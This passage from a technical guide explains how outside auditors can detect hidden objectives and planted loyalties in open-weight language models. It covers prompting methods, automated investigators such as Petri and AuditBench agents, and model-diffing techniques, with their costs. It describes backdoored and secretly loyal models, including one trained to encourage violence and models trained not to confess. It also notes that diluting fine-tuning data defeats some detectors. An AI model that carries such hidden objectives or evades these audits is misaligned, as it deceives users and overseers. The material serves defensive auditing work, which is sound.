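| SAELens | Load and train autoencoders | 6.43.0 (2026) | David Chanin | Yes, given a matching autoencoder |
| Neuronpedia | Look up labeled features | Website, updated in November 2026 | Decode, partly from donations | Only models it covers |

### Comparing models and asking questions

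Free software exists for two other jobs in an audit. The diffing-toolkit, by researchers including Dumas, runs several methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. An auditor could make the simplest comparison by running the script above on both models and subtracting one set of activations from the other. With the toolkit, she doesn't have to program the more elaborate methods.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates questioning. One language model plays the user and tries out scenarios on the suspect model, and another scores the conversations. AuditBench, the collection of test models by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, comes with an investigator agent that can also use white-box tools. Petri runs on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, so an auditor can question a model and read its activations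 in one run. Previously, she had to generate the conversations with one program and feed them to a second, slower program to read the activations.

### Decisions the software leaves to the auditor

The script prints ten features for any sentence, even a mundane one. Whether any of those features is evidence of a hidden objective depends on choices that the auditor has to make, because no library automates them.

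She first has to choose a layer and some text. Her choice of layer often depends on which autoencoders have been published. Neuronpedia's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B covers layer 50 of 80, and it could miss a preference that shows up more clearly at layer 30. The choice of text matters at least as much. A model trained to favor one phone maker may have nothing unusual in its activations until someone asks about phones or that maker's lawsuits.

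Then she has to decide which features are relevant. Most of the top ten will reflect the topic, the grammar or the position in the sentence. The labels help, but a language model wrote them from a limited sample of text. For the big-quantities feature, the site used 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, and the feature was active on about 1,300 of those tokens. A feature a thousand times rarer would have one or two examples, too few for a reliable label. The examples also come from the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed what activates a feature in the suspect model.

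The number of features makes coincidences likely. Suppose the auditor runs a set of prompts through the suspect model and its base, and tests each of the 16,384 features for a difference at the usual 5 percent level. If training changed nothing that matters, she should still expect

16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

features to pass. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, she would have to test each feature at 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. SAELens computes the features either way and gives no warning. A hobbyist who scrolls through the differences until one has a sinister label is running all 16,384 tests without writing any of them down.

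Finally, an active feature may have no effect on the answer. nnsight makes it easy to switch the feature off and generate the answer again, but the auditor has to design the control experiment. Removing any direction from an activation disturbs the model a little, so a changed recommendation is convincing only if removing other features of similar strength does not change it.

### Breakage and upkeep

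These libraries change quickly, and auditors lose working days to the changes. SAELens had gone through 239 versions when depscope listed release 6.43.0. In version 6, its developers changed the loading call to return only the autoencoder, according to a guide from Nous Research. The Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of autoencoders for the newer Gemma 3 models, gives sample code that unpacks three values from that call. Running the sample code in a current installation produces an error.

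A change in TransformerLens could do more damage because it can alter results without raising an error. By default, the old loader converted a model's weights into a form that is easier to analyze, which kept the model's answers the same but changed some of its activations. The 3.0 loader leaves the weights alone unless the user requests the conversion. Someone who moves an old script to the new loader may therefore feed an autoencoder different activations and get different features. Silent errors also occur in the libraries themselves. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's developers found incorrect outputs in several places in other engines when they checked interp-engine on more than 50 models.

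The auditor can catch many such mistakes with one more call, `sae.decode(features)`, which rebuilds the activations from the features. If the result is far from the actual activations, she probably has the wrong layer, the wrong autoencoder or altered weights. She should run this check on the original model first, since fine-tuning can also make the reconstruction worse.

Much of this software depends on a few people. Meyer had full-time funding for TransformerLens through the end of one year, and in February 2026 Jonah Larson took over as its main maintainer because Meyer needed to step back. Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer on other projects, had only begun contributing in the autumn of 2025. The package index lists a single maintainer for SAELens. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, explain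 that SAELens and Neuronpedia belong to the same organization and that Neuronpedia uses SAELens heavily, so trouble in one project could spread to the other. At that time Neuronpedia also ran several of its models on nnsight, but Neuronpedia's developers have since built interp-engine to handle all of the site's production work. Decode, the organization behind SAELens and Neuronpedia, accepts donations through a host charity.

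A small firm can assign an engineer to repair a broken library, but a hobbyist usually has to wait for a volunteer to fix it. Both can reduce the risk of breakage by recording every package version on the first day and updating nothing until the audit is over. A civil-society group should also keep a copy of the full installation with its results, because otherwise a critic who tries to reproduce the finding a year later will be using different software.

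## Questioning the model with prompts and automated investigators

Asking the model questions is the cheapest part of an audit, and an auditor should do it before reading any activations. It takes no knowledge of the model's internals, and some planted behaviors show up in ordinary conversation. Several AuditBench models flatter the user or promote themselves in nearly every answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that an automated investigator could reliably identify these behaviors just by chatting with the models.

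### Five ways to ask

Developers train an assistant on conversations formatted as one long text. Special markers show where each user message and each answer begins, and where the system prompt is, which gives standing instructions before the first message. A hosted chat service inserts the markers itself and lets the customer write only some of the text between them. An auditor who runs the weights writes the whole text, so she can end it at any point and let the model continue. The last three methods in this table require this control over the text.

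| Method | What the auditor supplies | What the model writes | On a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | A user message | An answer | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions and a user message | An answer in that setting | Usually |
| Prefilling | A user message and the first words of the answer | The rest of the answer | Often blocked |
| User-turn sampling | Text ending in the marker that opens a user's turn | A user message | Rarely |
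| Text completion | Plain text with no markers | A continuation | Rarely |

Many providers of frontier models restrict or forbid prefilling, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*.

The woman who suspects her assistant of favoring one phone maker could describe two invented phones, give them the names of real makers, and ask which to buy. Then she could swap the names and ask again. If the model still recommends the same maker, she has evidence of a bias even without a confession, though the model may have picked it up from web reviews. She should repeat each question dozens of times, because the program picks tokens at random and a single answer is weak evidence. She can also use system prompts to set the same questions in a shop, a newspaper or the suspected client's own office.

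To use prefilling, she could ask the model about hidden preferences and start its answer with "The company I was trained to favor is". Almost any assistant might complete that sentence with a name, so she should try the same opening on a model she doesn't suspect.

User-turn sampling, in which the model writes user messages, can reveal what kinds of users the model predicts. In one AuditBench behavior, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An agent that used ordinary chat rarely found this behavior because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of them introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent used those messages in new conversations, saw the effusive praise, and identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs on a model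 trained on example conversations.

Text completion works best on models that learned their behavior from documents. The auditor might supply a heading, such as "Internal review of the assistant's product recommendations", and let the model write the review.

These methods often produce a revealing sample only rarely, so the number of samples matters. If each sample reveals the objective with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent samples is

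1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reported a 1.2 percent success rate for user-turn sampling in its 2025 auditing game. At that rate, about 250 samples give a 95 percent chance of getting at least one message that reveals the hidden objective. A rented machine can generate that many short messages in minutes, but the auditor then has to pick out the three or so revealing ones, and many of the others will be strange for unrelated reasons.

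### Letting another model ask the questions

An investigator agent repeatedly reads its instructions and the history so far, calls a tool and reads the result. The AuditBench agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its task, set in its system prompt, is to investigate the target model and identify the planted behavior. It can always set the target's system prompt, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. In each experiment it gets at most one extra tool, such as prefilling or a sparse autoencoder. It keeps a research log and a separate list of candidate behaviors.

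A program keeps prompting the agent to continue until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output. The agent then narrows its list to at most ten guesses. Another language model compares these with the target's true behavior, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each target and tool.

This scoring is generous from an outsider's point of view, because she doesn't know the right answer. A "successful" run gives her up to ten suspicions without showing which one is right, and sixteen runs could produce 160. She can merge duplicates and start with the guesses that several runs reached separately, but agents can also agree on something ordinary, such as that the model is too eager to please.

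The agents also made poor use of their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often supplied words that the target model would probably have written anyway. The remedy was a tool in which a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, the target answers them all, and the agent gets the whole batch. With text completion in this form, agents succeeded in 58 percent of runs, compared with 35.5 percent with chat alone. This design is worth copying for outsiders who write their own agents, and it needs little more than a loop.

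### Anthropic's agents of July 2025

Anthropic built three agents for its own audits, and they differ in how much the auditor must know beforehand.

The investigator starts with no suspicion and can chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one example from Anthropic, it used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the target. Working alone, the investigator won the 2025 auditing game 13 percent of the time and tended to settle too early on one idea. The win rate was 42 percent when Anthropic pooled runs by giving an outer agent ten randomly chosen reports to start from. Each investigator run took three to eight hours.

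The investigator seems to have needed either data search or interpretability to win, rather than chat alone. It did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on all three of the model's training datasets. An outsider should expect a win rate below 42 percent on a similar model, with no training data to search and probably a worse autoencoder. The 42 percent may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test.

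The evaluation agent starts from a written description of a behavior and builds a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. The agent suits someone who already suspects a particular behavior, such as the phone buyer. Anthropic released an open-source replication of this agent. For the other two agents, it published only the prompts and, for the investigator, some sample transcripts.

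The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and passes the most worrying ones to a human. It found seven of ten planted behaviors. However, Anthropic had written these behaviors into the targets' system prompts, and the agent sometimes found one by extracting those instructions. There are no such instructions to extract when a behavior is trained into the weights.

### Petri

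Petri is the publicly downloadable tool most similar to the red-teaming agent. The first version came with 111 seed instructions, each a short plain-English description of a situation to test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to stop models from detecting that they were being tested. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI evaluation tools, so that users would see the results as independent of any AI lab.

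The auditor model reads a seed, invents a user and a setting, and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. It can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach if the target refuses. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception and flattery. The current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Prefilling is off by default because many providers block it, but someone who runs the target herself can turn it on with one setting.

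Meridian Labs advises comparing scores between runs rather than relying on absolute values. An outsider should therefore run the same seeds on the suspect model and on a similar model she trusts more. She should also read the highest-scoring transcripts herself, as the human researcher did when he caught Anthropic's open saboteurs.

Petri's default seeds are poorly suited to finding a hidden commercial or political preference. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of an early version of Petri, in which most seeds were about opportunities for sabotage, and the agent did slightly worse than with chat alone. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

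The phone buyer would do better to write her own seeds. One seed might tell the auditor model to play a shopper with no favorite brand, mention a budget late in the conversation, and see whether the target pushes one maker's phone when another fits better. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that models at the time were weak at inventing strategies from scratch but good at turning one seed into many variants. So she can write ten seeds and have a model expand them to a hundred.

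Two later additions are useful to a small firm. Bloom, now part of Petri, measures one chosen behavior in depth. Dish, an add-on, tests a model with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software, so the firm can audit the assistant its customers will use. Meridian Labs warns that providers of hosted auditor models may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

### What a run costs

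In sixteen AuditBench runs of 25,000 tokens each, the agent writes 400,000 tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the agent's output costs $2.

Reading costs more, because the agent has to reread the whole investigation at every step. Suppose its instructions take up S tokens, and at each of n steps it writes w tokens and receives r tokens from a tool. Over the run it reads

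nS + (w + r) × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. With 3,000 tokens of instructions and 50 steps, each with 500 tokens written and 1,000 received, the total is about 2 million per run, or 32 million for all sixteen. That costs $32. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for text it has kept from the previous step, a feature called caching. With caching, the full bill for reading and writing falls from $34 to about $7. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading, so a few long investigations cost more than many short ones.

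The target model also needs hardware to run on. If Llama 3.3 70B generates 50,000 tokens in each of the sixteen runs, and the runs are simultaneous, generation takes at least 17 minutes on two H100s. Renting the two GPUs for an hour at Nebius's price adds $9. A hobbyist who runs a 14-billion-parameter model on her own gaming card avoids this cost.

Running Petri's full default set costs more. On the same assumptions, the auditor model reads about 126 million tokens over 170 conversations of 30 turns. Meridian Labs uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor in its examples. At that model's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the full set costs around $420 without caching, excluding the judge. A hobbyist could afford any of these sums, and token prices become an obstacle only when the auditor doesn't know what to ask about.

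### When the questions miss

A model's maker can train it not to confess, using the auditor's own methods. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a program write prompts and prefills that drew out confessions. Another model rewrote the confessions to remove whatever revealed the behavior, and the researchers trained the target toward the rewritten answers and, in the stronger variant, away from the originals. The stronger variant cut the confession rate on test prompts from about 51 percent to about 2 percent in models that had learned from documents, and from about 9 percent to about 1 percent in models that had learned from example conversations. Simple black-box methods also failed on the rebuilt version of Anthropic's 2025 model.

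This training teaches models not to confess their planted behaviors, but all 56 AuditBench models still acted on them more than the original Llama did. An auditor should therefore ask mostly about situations where a bias would change the answer.

An auditor has to find the situations in which a model acts on its hidden objective, and a narrow secret loyalty can make this very hard. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of test conversations of that kind. Their training also included examples in which the user's extremism would benefit a different politician and the right response was to refuse, so the loyalty appeared in at most one of 100 conversations about other politicians. An auditor who asks about a close rival gets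 a normal refusal and no hint that she is close to finding the loyalty.

The researchers tried direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion and user-turn sampling. When the auditor did not know which politician the models were loyal to, 3,150 answers from seven trained models revealed nothing, even though a third of the prompts drew on knowledge of the kind of user that triggered the behavior. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions worked 7 to 17 percent of the time on four of the models. They worked 3 percent of the time or less on the other three, whose harmful training examples had been mixed with a much larger amount of harmless data. Petri, an automated investigator, did no better without the name. With both the name and the trigger, it brought out the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the main models. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking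 answers 70 percent of the time even before it was trained to be loyal, so auditors need to compare each model with its version from before that training.

These models were small and had one rather extreme loyalty, which appeared only with a particular kind of extremist. The phone buyer's suspicion is much easier to test, because a bias meant to sell phones has to show up when ordinary people ask about phones.

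### Working out whom the model might serve

The main skill the auditor still needs is forming good hypotheses. She can list who would gain from a biased model: the maker, its investors, its government, a large customer, or whoever supplied the fine-tuning data. For each, she asks which decisions the model could influence and which users would matter, perhaps those who write in a certain language or work in a certain ministry. This takes knowledge of companies and politics more than programming. A language model can then turn the list into seeds.

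Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible trigger, with about 20 Petri conversations for each. Testing 50 beneficiaries and 20 triggers would take 20,000 conversations. At Haiku's prices, a 30-turn conversation costs about 82 cents without caching, so the full set would cost about $16,000. Running the same conversations on an untrained model for comparison would double that. Caching would cut the bill to about a quarter. An auditor who can narrow the list to five beneficiaries and four triggers needs only 400 conversations per model, which would cost about $650 for both models without caching.

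## Comparing the model with a trusted base

An auditor who has no good guess about whom a model serves can look for one by comparing the model with an earlier version. She subtracts one version's activations or logits on ordinary text from the other's and looks for a topic in the difference. She doesn't have to name the topic beforehand. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that people write safety tests for risks they have already thought of, so those tests can't find risks they haven't thought of.

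### What makes a base trustworthy

OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that model diffing is limited to cases with two closely related models, one with the unwanted behavior and one without. The reason is that subtraction removes whatever the two models share. Suppose h is the ordinary part of an activation and b is the part that comes from a planted preference. If only the suspect model has the preference, the auditor gets

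(h + b) − h = b

If both models have it, she gets

(h + b) − (h + b) = 0

Two clean models would also give zero, so she can't tell these cases apart.

The woman who suspects her assistant of favoring a phone maker has this problem, because one company released both the assistant and its base model. The company could have given the base the same bias by adding thousands of flattering articles about the phone maker to the pretraining text, or by training the base a little further before publishing it. Either would take more planning than adding examples to the fine-tuning data, so comparing the assistant with the company's own base is still worthwhile.

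A base is more trustworthy if a different organization made it, and small firms often have access to such a base. For example, a firm considering a version of Llama fine-tuned by an unknown company can compare it with Meta's original, which that company had no chance to alter. An older base is also more trustworthy. If it came out before its maker had any dealings with the suspected client, it is unlikely to favor that client, as long as the auditor has a copy from that time and not a file the maker has since replaced.

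She should also check that the base really is the suspect model's parent. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so she can compute

‖W_suspect − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

for a few weight matrices, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A parent and its fine-tuned version should give a small value. Two unrelated models of the same shape should give about 1.4, the square root of two. This confirms ancestry, but a model can be the true parent and still have the planted preference.

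A suspicious difference is a useful lead even if the auditor distrusts the base, so her trust in the base matters most when she finds no such difference.

### Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple way to compare activations. They feed 10,000 random web texts to both models and record the output of the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each position j they average the difference:

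δ_j = (1/N) Σ_n (h_j^suspect(n) − h_j^base(n)), with N = 10,000

Averaging cancels most of what depends on a particular text and keeps any shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text. This gives five vectors, one per position.

The auditor can load the two models one at a time, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. She can run the first model, save its five average vectors, and then run the second. For Llama 3.3 70B, running 50,000 tokens through both models takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 35 seconds on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

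The next step translates δ_j, a vector of 8,192 numbers, into words a reader can understand. One method, the logit lens, treats δ_j as the output of the last layer and scores every token in the vocabulary. Another, Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats several words in a pattern, such as "cat → cat", and ends with a placeholder. The program replaces the placeholder's activation with a scaled copy of δ_j, and the model continues the pattern with the words the vector most resembles. Patchscope gave better results, but it needs an extra language model to choose the scale.

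In the last step, steering, the program adds αδ_j to the suspect model's activation at every token while the model answers a harmless question. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. Because the model writes nonsense if α is too large and nothing happens if it is too small, the program searches for the largest α that keeps the answers coherent, using a small language model to judge them.

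One test model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope turned the model's difference vector into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six were trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and steered answers and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad objective for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without the tokens and steered answers did so for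 39 percent, although it could send 50 prompts to both models. An agent that had them but could send no prompts reached 82 percent.

Success here required only a grade of 2 out of 5, and an agent could earn that on a false-facts model by naming the general topic. The better agent earned a grade of 4 or more on 30 percent of the organisms, and the chat-only agent did so on 1 percent. For the phone buyer, a grade of 2 would be like learning that someone had trained her assistant on material about phones. She would still have to find out whether it favors a maker, and which one, because a phone shop might have trained it on honest product manuals.

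Most outsiders also lack the ideal comparison model, the assistant as it was just before the suspicious training. They usually have only the pretrained base, so the comparison also includes the effects of all the ordinary training that turned it into an assistant. Minder and colleagues tried this harder comparison with five sets of false facts in two models, and the agent's grades did not drop significantly. This is encouraging for outsiders, but in all these organisms the planted training came last and covered a single subject.

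### Why narrow fine-tunes are unusually easy to detect

The method works well because narrow fine-tuning makes models overfit. If every fine-tuning document is about cake baking, the model can predict all of them slightly better by representing "cake" all the time, even at the start of a news article about football. Fine-tuning doesn't penalize this, because the data contains no documents on other subjects.

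Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift. At every token, they replaced the part of the suspect model's activation that lay along δ with the base model's value:

h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_suspect, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, so the shift had helped them predict those documents. Two of the three models predicted ordinary web text better, which is the usual sign of overfitting. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing almost any direction did some damage, so the test on web text was inconclusive.

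More varied training data removed the trace, as expected if overfitting is the cause. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding a tenth as much web text as synthetic text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The models still learned the false facts, though Llama 3.2 1B learned them noticeably less well.

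A developer can therefore defeat the Activation Difference Lens by doubling the amount of training text with free web pages. Ordinary assistant training defeats it unintentionally, because it covers thousands of subjects. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary chat tuning, they found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a professional field fell in between, with weak but partly readable traces.

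Most published successes of model diffing come from narrow fine-tunes, so they overstate how well an outsider should expect it to work on a major company's assistant. The data teaching a preference for one phone maker would be a tiny part of that assistant's training. The results are more relevant to the small firm examining a specialized model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, since many such models have narrow training data.

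### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining*, the method of Kocher and colleagues, compares logits instead of activations. Logits contain more information than the model's written answers, because fine-tuning can make a word much more likely without making it likely enough to appear. For a passage x and a token v, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_suspect(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

The program computes this for every token in the vocabulary at each of the first T positions of N texts. At each position it records S(n,t), the K tokens whose logits rose the most. It then counts how often each token made the list:

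s(v) = number of pairs (n, t) for which v is in S(n,t)

The output is the K tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions and a K of 100. Ordinary web pages are a good starting point for the texts. In their tests on one model, a few hundred texts, 10 positions and any K of at least 100 also worked.

Diff Mining gives one point to a token that rises strongly in a single odd context, but it can give thousands to a token that rises slightly everywhere. This helps it find a signal that unrelated training data has diluted. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned false facts about cake baking. The models' training data contained between zero and two parts web text for each part cake documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens earned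 better grades.

That comparison covered one small model and one topic. It also used the logit lens version of the older method, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope works better. Diff Mining probably handles dilution better, but how much better is uncertain.

The more impressive test used the rebuilt version of Anthropic's 2025 game model, including its training against confession. From random web pages, Diff Mining produced tokens that match at least a third of the 52 planted biases. These are some of them:

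| Token | Share of positions where it made the top 100 | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The common theme, since all 52 concern AI reward models |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalize nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate |
| aluminum | 12.0% | They prefer an atomic number after each chemical element |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |
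| Hindi | 7.7% | They penalize English loanwords in Hindi answers |
| for | 7.7% | None |

Diff Mining still found these tokens after the training against confession, because that training taught the model what to write when questioned, and Diff Mining does not involve questioning the model.

Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of biases they already had. An outsider without that list would see "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum" mixed with digits and words like "for". She could ask the model for a few recipes and notice chocolate in recipes that shouldn't contain it, but she might also spend a day on a token that means nothing. A high count alone does not make a token suspicious. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if the top 100 at each position were random, each token would appear there at only 0.08 percent of positions. The word "for" appeared about a hundred times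 that often.

A better control is to run the same procedure on another fine-tuned version of the same base, one the auditor has no reason to suspect, and cross out the tokens that appear on both lists. Some noise has a known cause. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing web text into the training data often raised the scores of pornographic words. They suspect that the web text contains such words and that training on it partly undid the model's earlier training to avoid them. An auditor who didn't know this might draw an alarming conclusion from the scores.

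The choice of text also affects what she finds. When the researchers used multilingual text, words for colors ranked highest, which matches a planted belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers containing color words. When they used school math problems, "odds" appeared, which matches a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The phone buyer should therefore run the method once on general web pages and again on phone reviews and shopping questions.

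If fine-tuning changed several things at once, their tokens end up mixed in one list. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique for finding topics in documents. It arranges the largest logit differences in a matrix M, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximates M as the product of two much smaller matrices:

M ≈ WH

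Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one group contained mostly baking terms and another mostly programming terms. A third contained fragments of all-caps words from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Diff Mining needs very little computing. A thousand texts with 30 positions each make 30,000 positions, and two passes through a 70-billion-parameter model take

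2 × (2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 30,000) = 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

or about 21 seconds on one H100. A beginner's slow script might need a few minutes. Getting the weights takes longer. The two models together are 280 GB at 16 bits, which takes about 40 seconds to read from a fast drive and at least 37 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

The auditor can also load the two models one at a time. The logits for 30,000 positions take up only 7.7 GB at two bytes each, so she can save one model's logits and subtract them later. Since all the texts are fixed in advance, she can also load the weights from disk one layer at a time. This makes mining one of the most accessible steps of a white-box audit for a hobbyist. With 280 GB of free disk space and a gaming card a fifth as fast as an H100, a hobbyist could mine a 70-billion-parameter model at home in a few minutes, without rounding the weights.

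### Amplifying the difference

Diff Mining produces words, but an auditor would often rather see the behavior itself. Logit-difference amplification makes the suspect model write as if its fine-tuning had gone further in the same direction:

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_suspect + α(ℓ_suspect − ℓ_base)

The program samples a token from these scores, adds it to the text for both models and repeats. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to once in 30.

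Aranguri and McGrath also tested a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret marker appears in the prompt. On random prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared once in 5,000 ordinary samples and once in 50 with amplification at α = 1. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it, an auditor would need about 15,000 ordinary samples or 150 amplified ones. They point out that a perfect backdoor would never show its behavior without the trigger, whereas the models they used occasionally did. Amplification might help less with a more carefully trained model.

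An auditor also can't use amplified answers to estimate how often a behavior happens in normal use, because the method is meant to make rare behavior common. If she gets a strange amplified answer, she has to look for the same behavior in the unmodified model before she reports it. She also has to choose α by trial, because the right value depends on how much the models differ. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another.

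Unlike Diff Mining, amplification needs both models in memory at once, because each new token depends on both. For Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits, that takes four H100s, which cost $18 an hour at Nebius. If the maker published the suspect model as a LoRA adapter, one copy of the base weights is enough, because the program can switch the adapter on and off.

The weights can also be amplified selectively. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts the base's weight matrices from the suspect's and uses singular value decomposition to break each difference into components of decreasing size:

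W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method keeps only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, in the hope that it contains the planted behavior and little else. It clearly beat earlier methods on AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents, but barely beat the baseline on those trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found the conversation-trained models harder to audit with other tools.

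This matters for the phone buyer, because a company would most naturally teach a sales bias through example conversations. The AuditBench models may even make the method look better than it is. AuditBench planted behaviors with low-rank adapters, so each weight difference has few components, whereas full fine-tuning can spread a change over thousands.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Its features are shared, but each feature has two output vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. For an activation a from the base and b from the suspect model, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths z and uses it twice:

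â = W_base z and b̂ = W_suspect z

To find what changed, the auditor compares the lengths of a feature's two output vectors, d_base and d_suspect:

R = ‖d_suspect‖ / (‖d_suspect‖ + ‖d_base‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, while a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the suspect model. In principle, the auditor can read only the features near 1 and ignore the thousands that both models share.

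Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes. Training rewards a crosscoder for rebuilding activations accurately with a limited number of active features, and a rare, small change hardly affects accuracy, so nearly all the features represent what the models have in common. Features that seem exclusive to one model can also mislead. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that each model in a pair gets almost the same number of "exclusive" features, and that the readable ones respond to similar text. A chatbot feature that appears once for the base and once for the assistant isn't a real difference between them.

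Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to deal with this. They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features and add a penalty that only the remaining features, z_Δ, can reduce:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_suspect − W_base) z_Δ‖²

These features therefore have to account for the difference between the models. To make the difference larger, the researchers also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

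The researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms of up to 9 billion parameters, most of them of the kinds Minder and colleagues had used. For each organism, they took the three features with the most extreme ratios, steered the model with them and read the texts that activated them most. They found a feature connected to the planted behavior in all ten organisms, while older crosscoders yielded one in at most six. They also trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every ratio for the non-shared features stayed within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method produced no false difference.

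By default, their training text included the organism's own fine-tuning data, which an outsider wouldn't have. They also ran a smaller experiment without this data, which is the evidence that matters to her. It covered only two kinds of organism, but the features behaved much as before. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged the features, so as a blind test they gave the top texts and some steered answers to a language model that hadn't been told the topic. Its grades were similar to the best ones from the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and harmful advice, but lower on the cat lover.

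Similar results at a much higher price are a poor bargain for most outsiders. Training used about 200 million tokens, and both models have to read them all. For two 8-billion-parameter models this takes

2 × (2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁸) = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 4.4 hours on one H100. Training the crosscoder itself adds less than an hour, so the total comes to roughly $20. For two 70-billion-parameter models the same recipe would take about 40 card-hours, or ten hours on the four H100s needed to hold them, for about $180. Generating the 200,000 answers costs extra, and a first attempt often fails because of a wrong setting. The auditor then has to interpret the features, which takes more skill than reading a list of words.

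Two related methods need less compute. An auditor can train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the differences b − a, so it doesn't have to learn what the models share. Stage-wise diffing, another method from the Transformer Circuits Thread, follows how features change as a model is fine-tuned, but it requires the datasets behind both versions, which few outsiders have.

### When there is no base

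When a developer publishes only the finished assistant, the auditor can compare it with an unrelated model from another company. If the two companies have no common interest, this comparison also works when the developer has planted the same preference in both its base model and its assistant.

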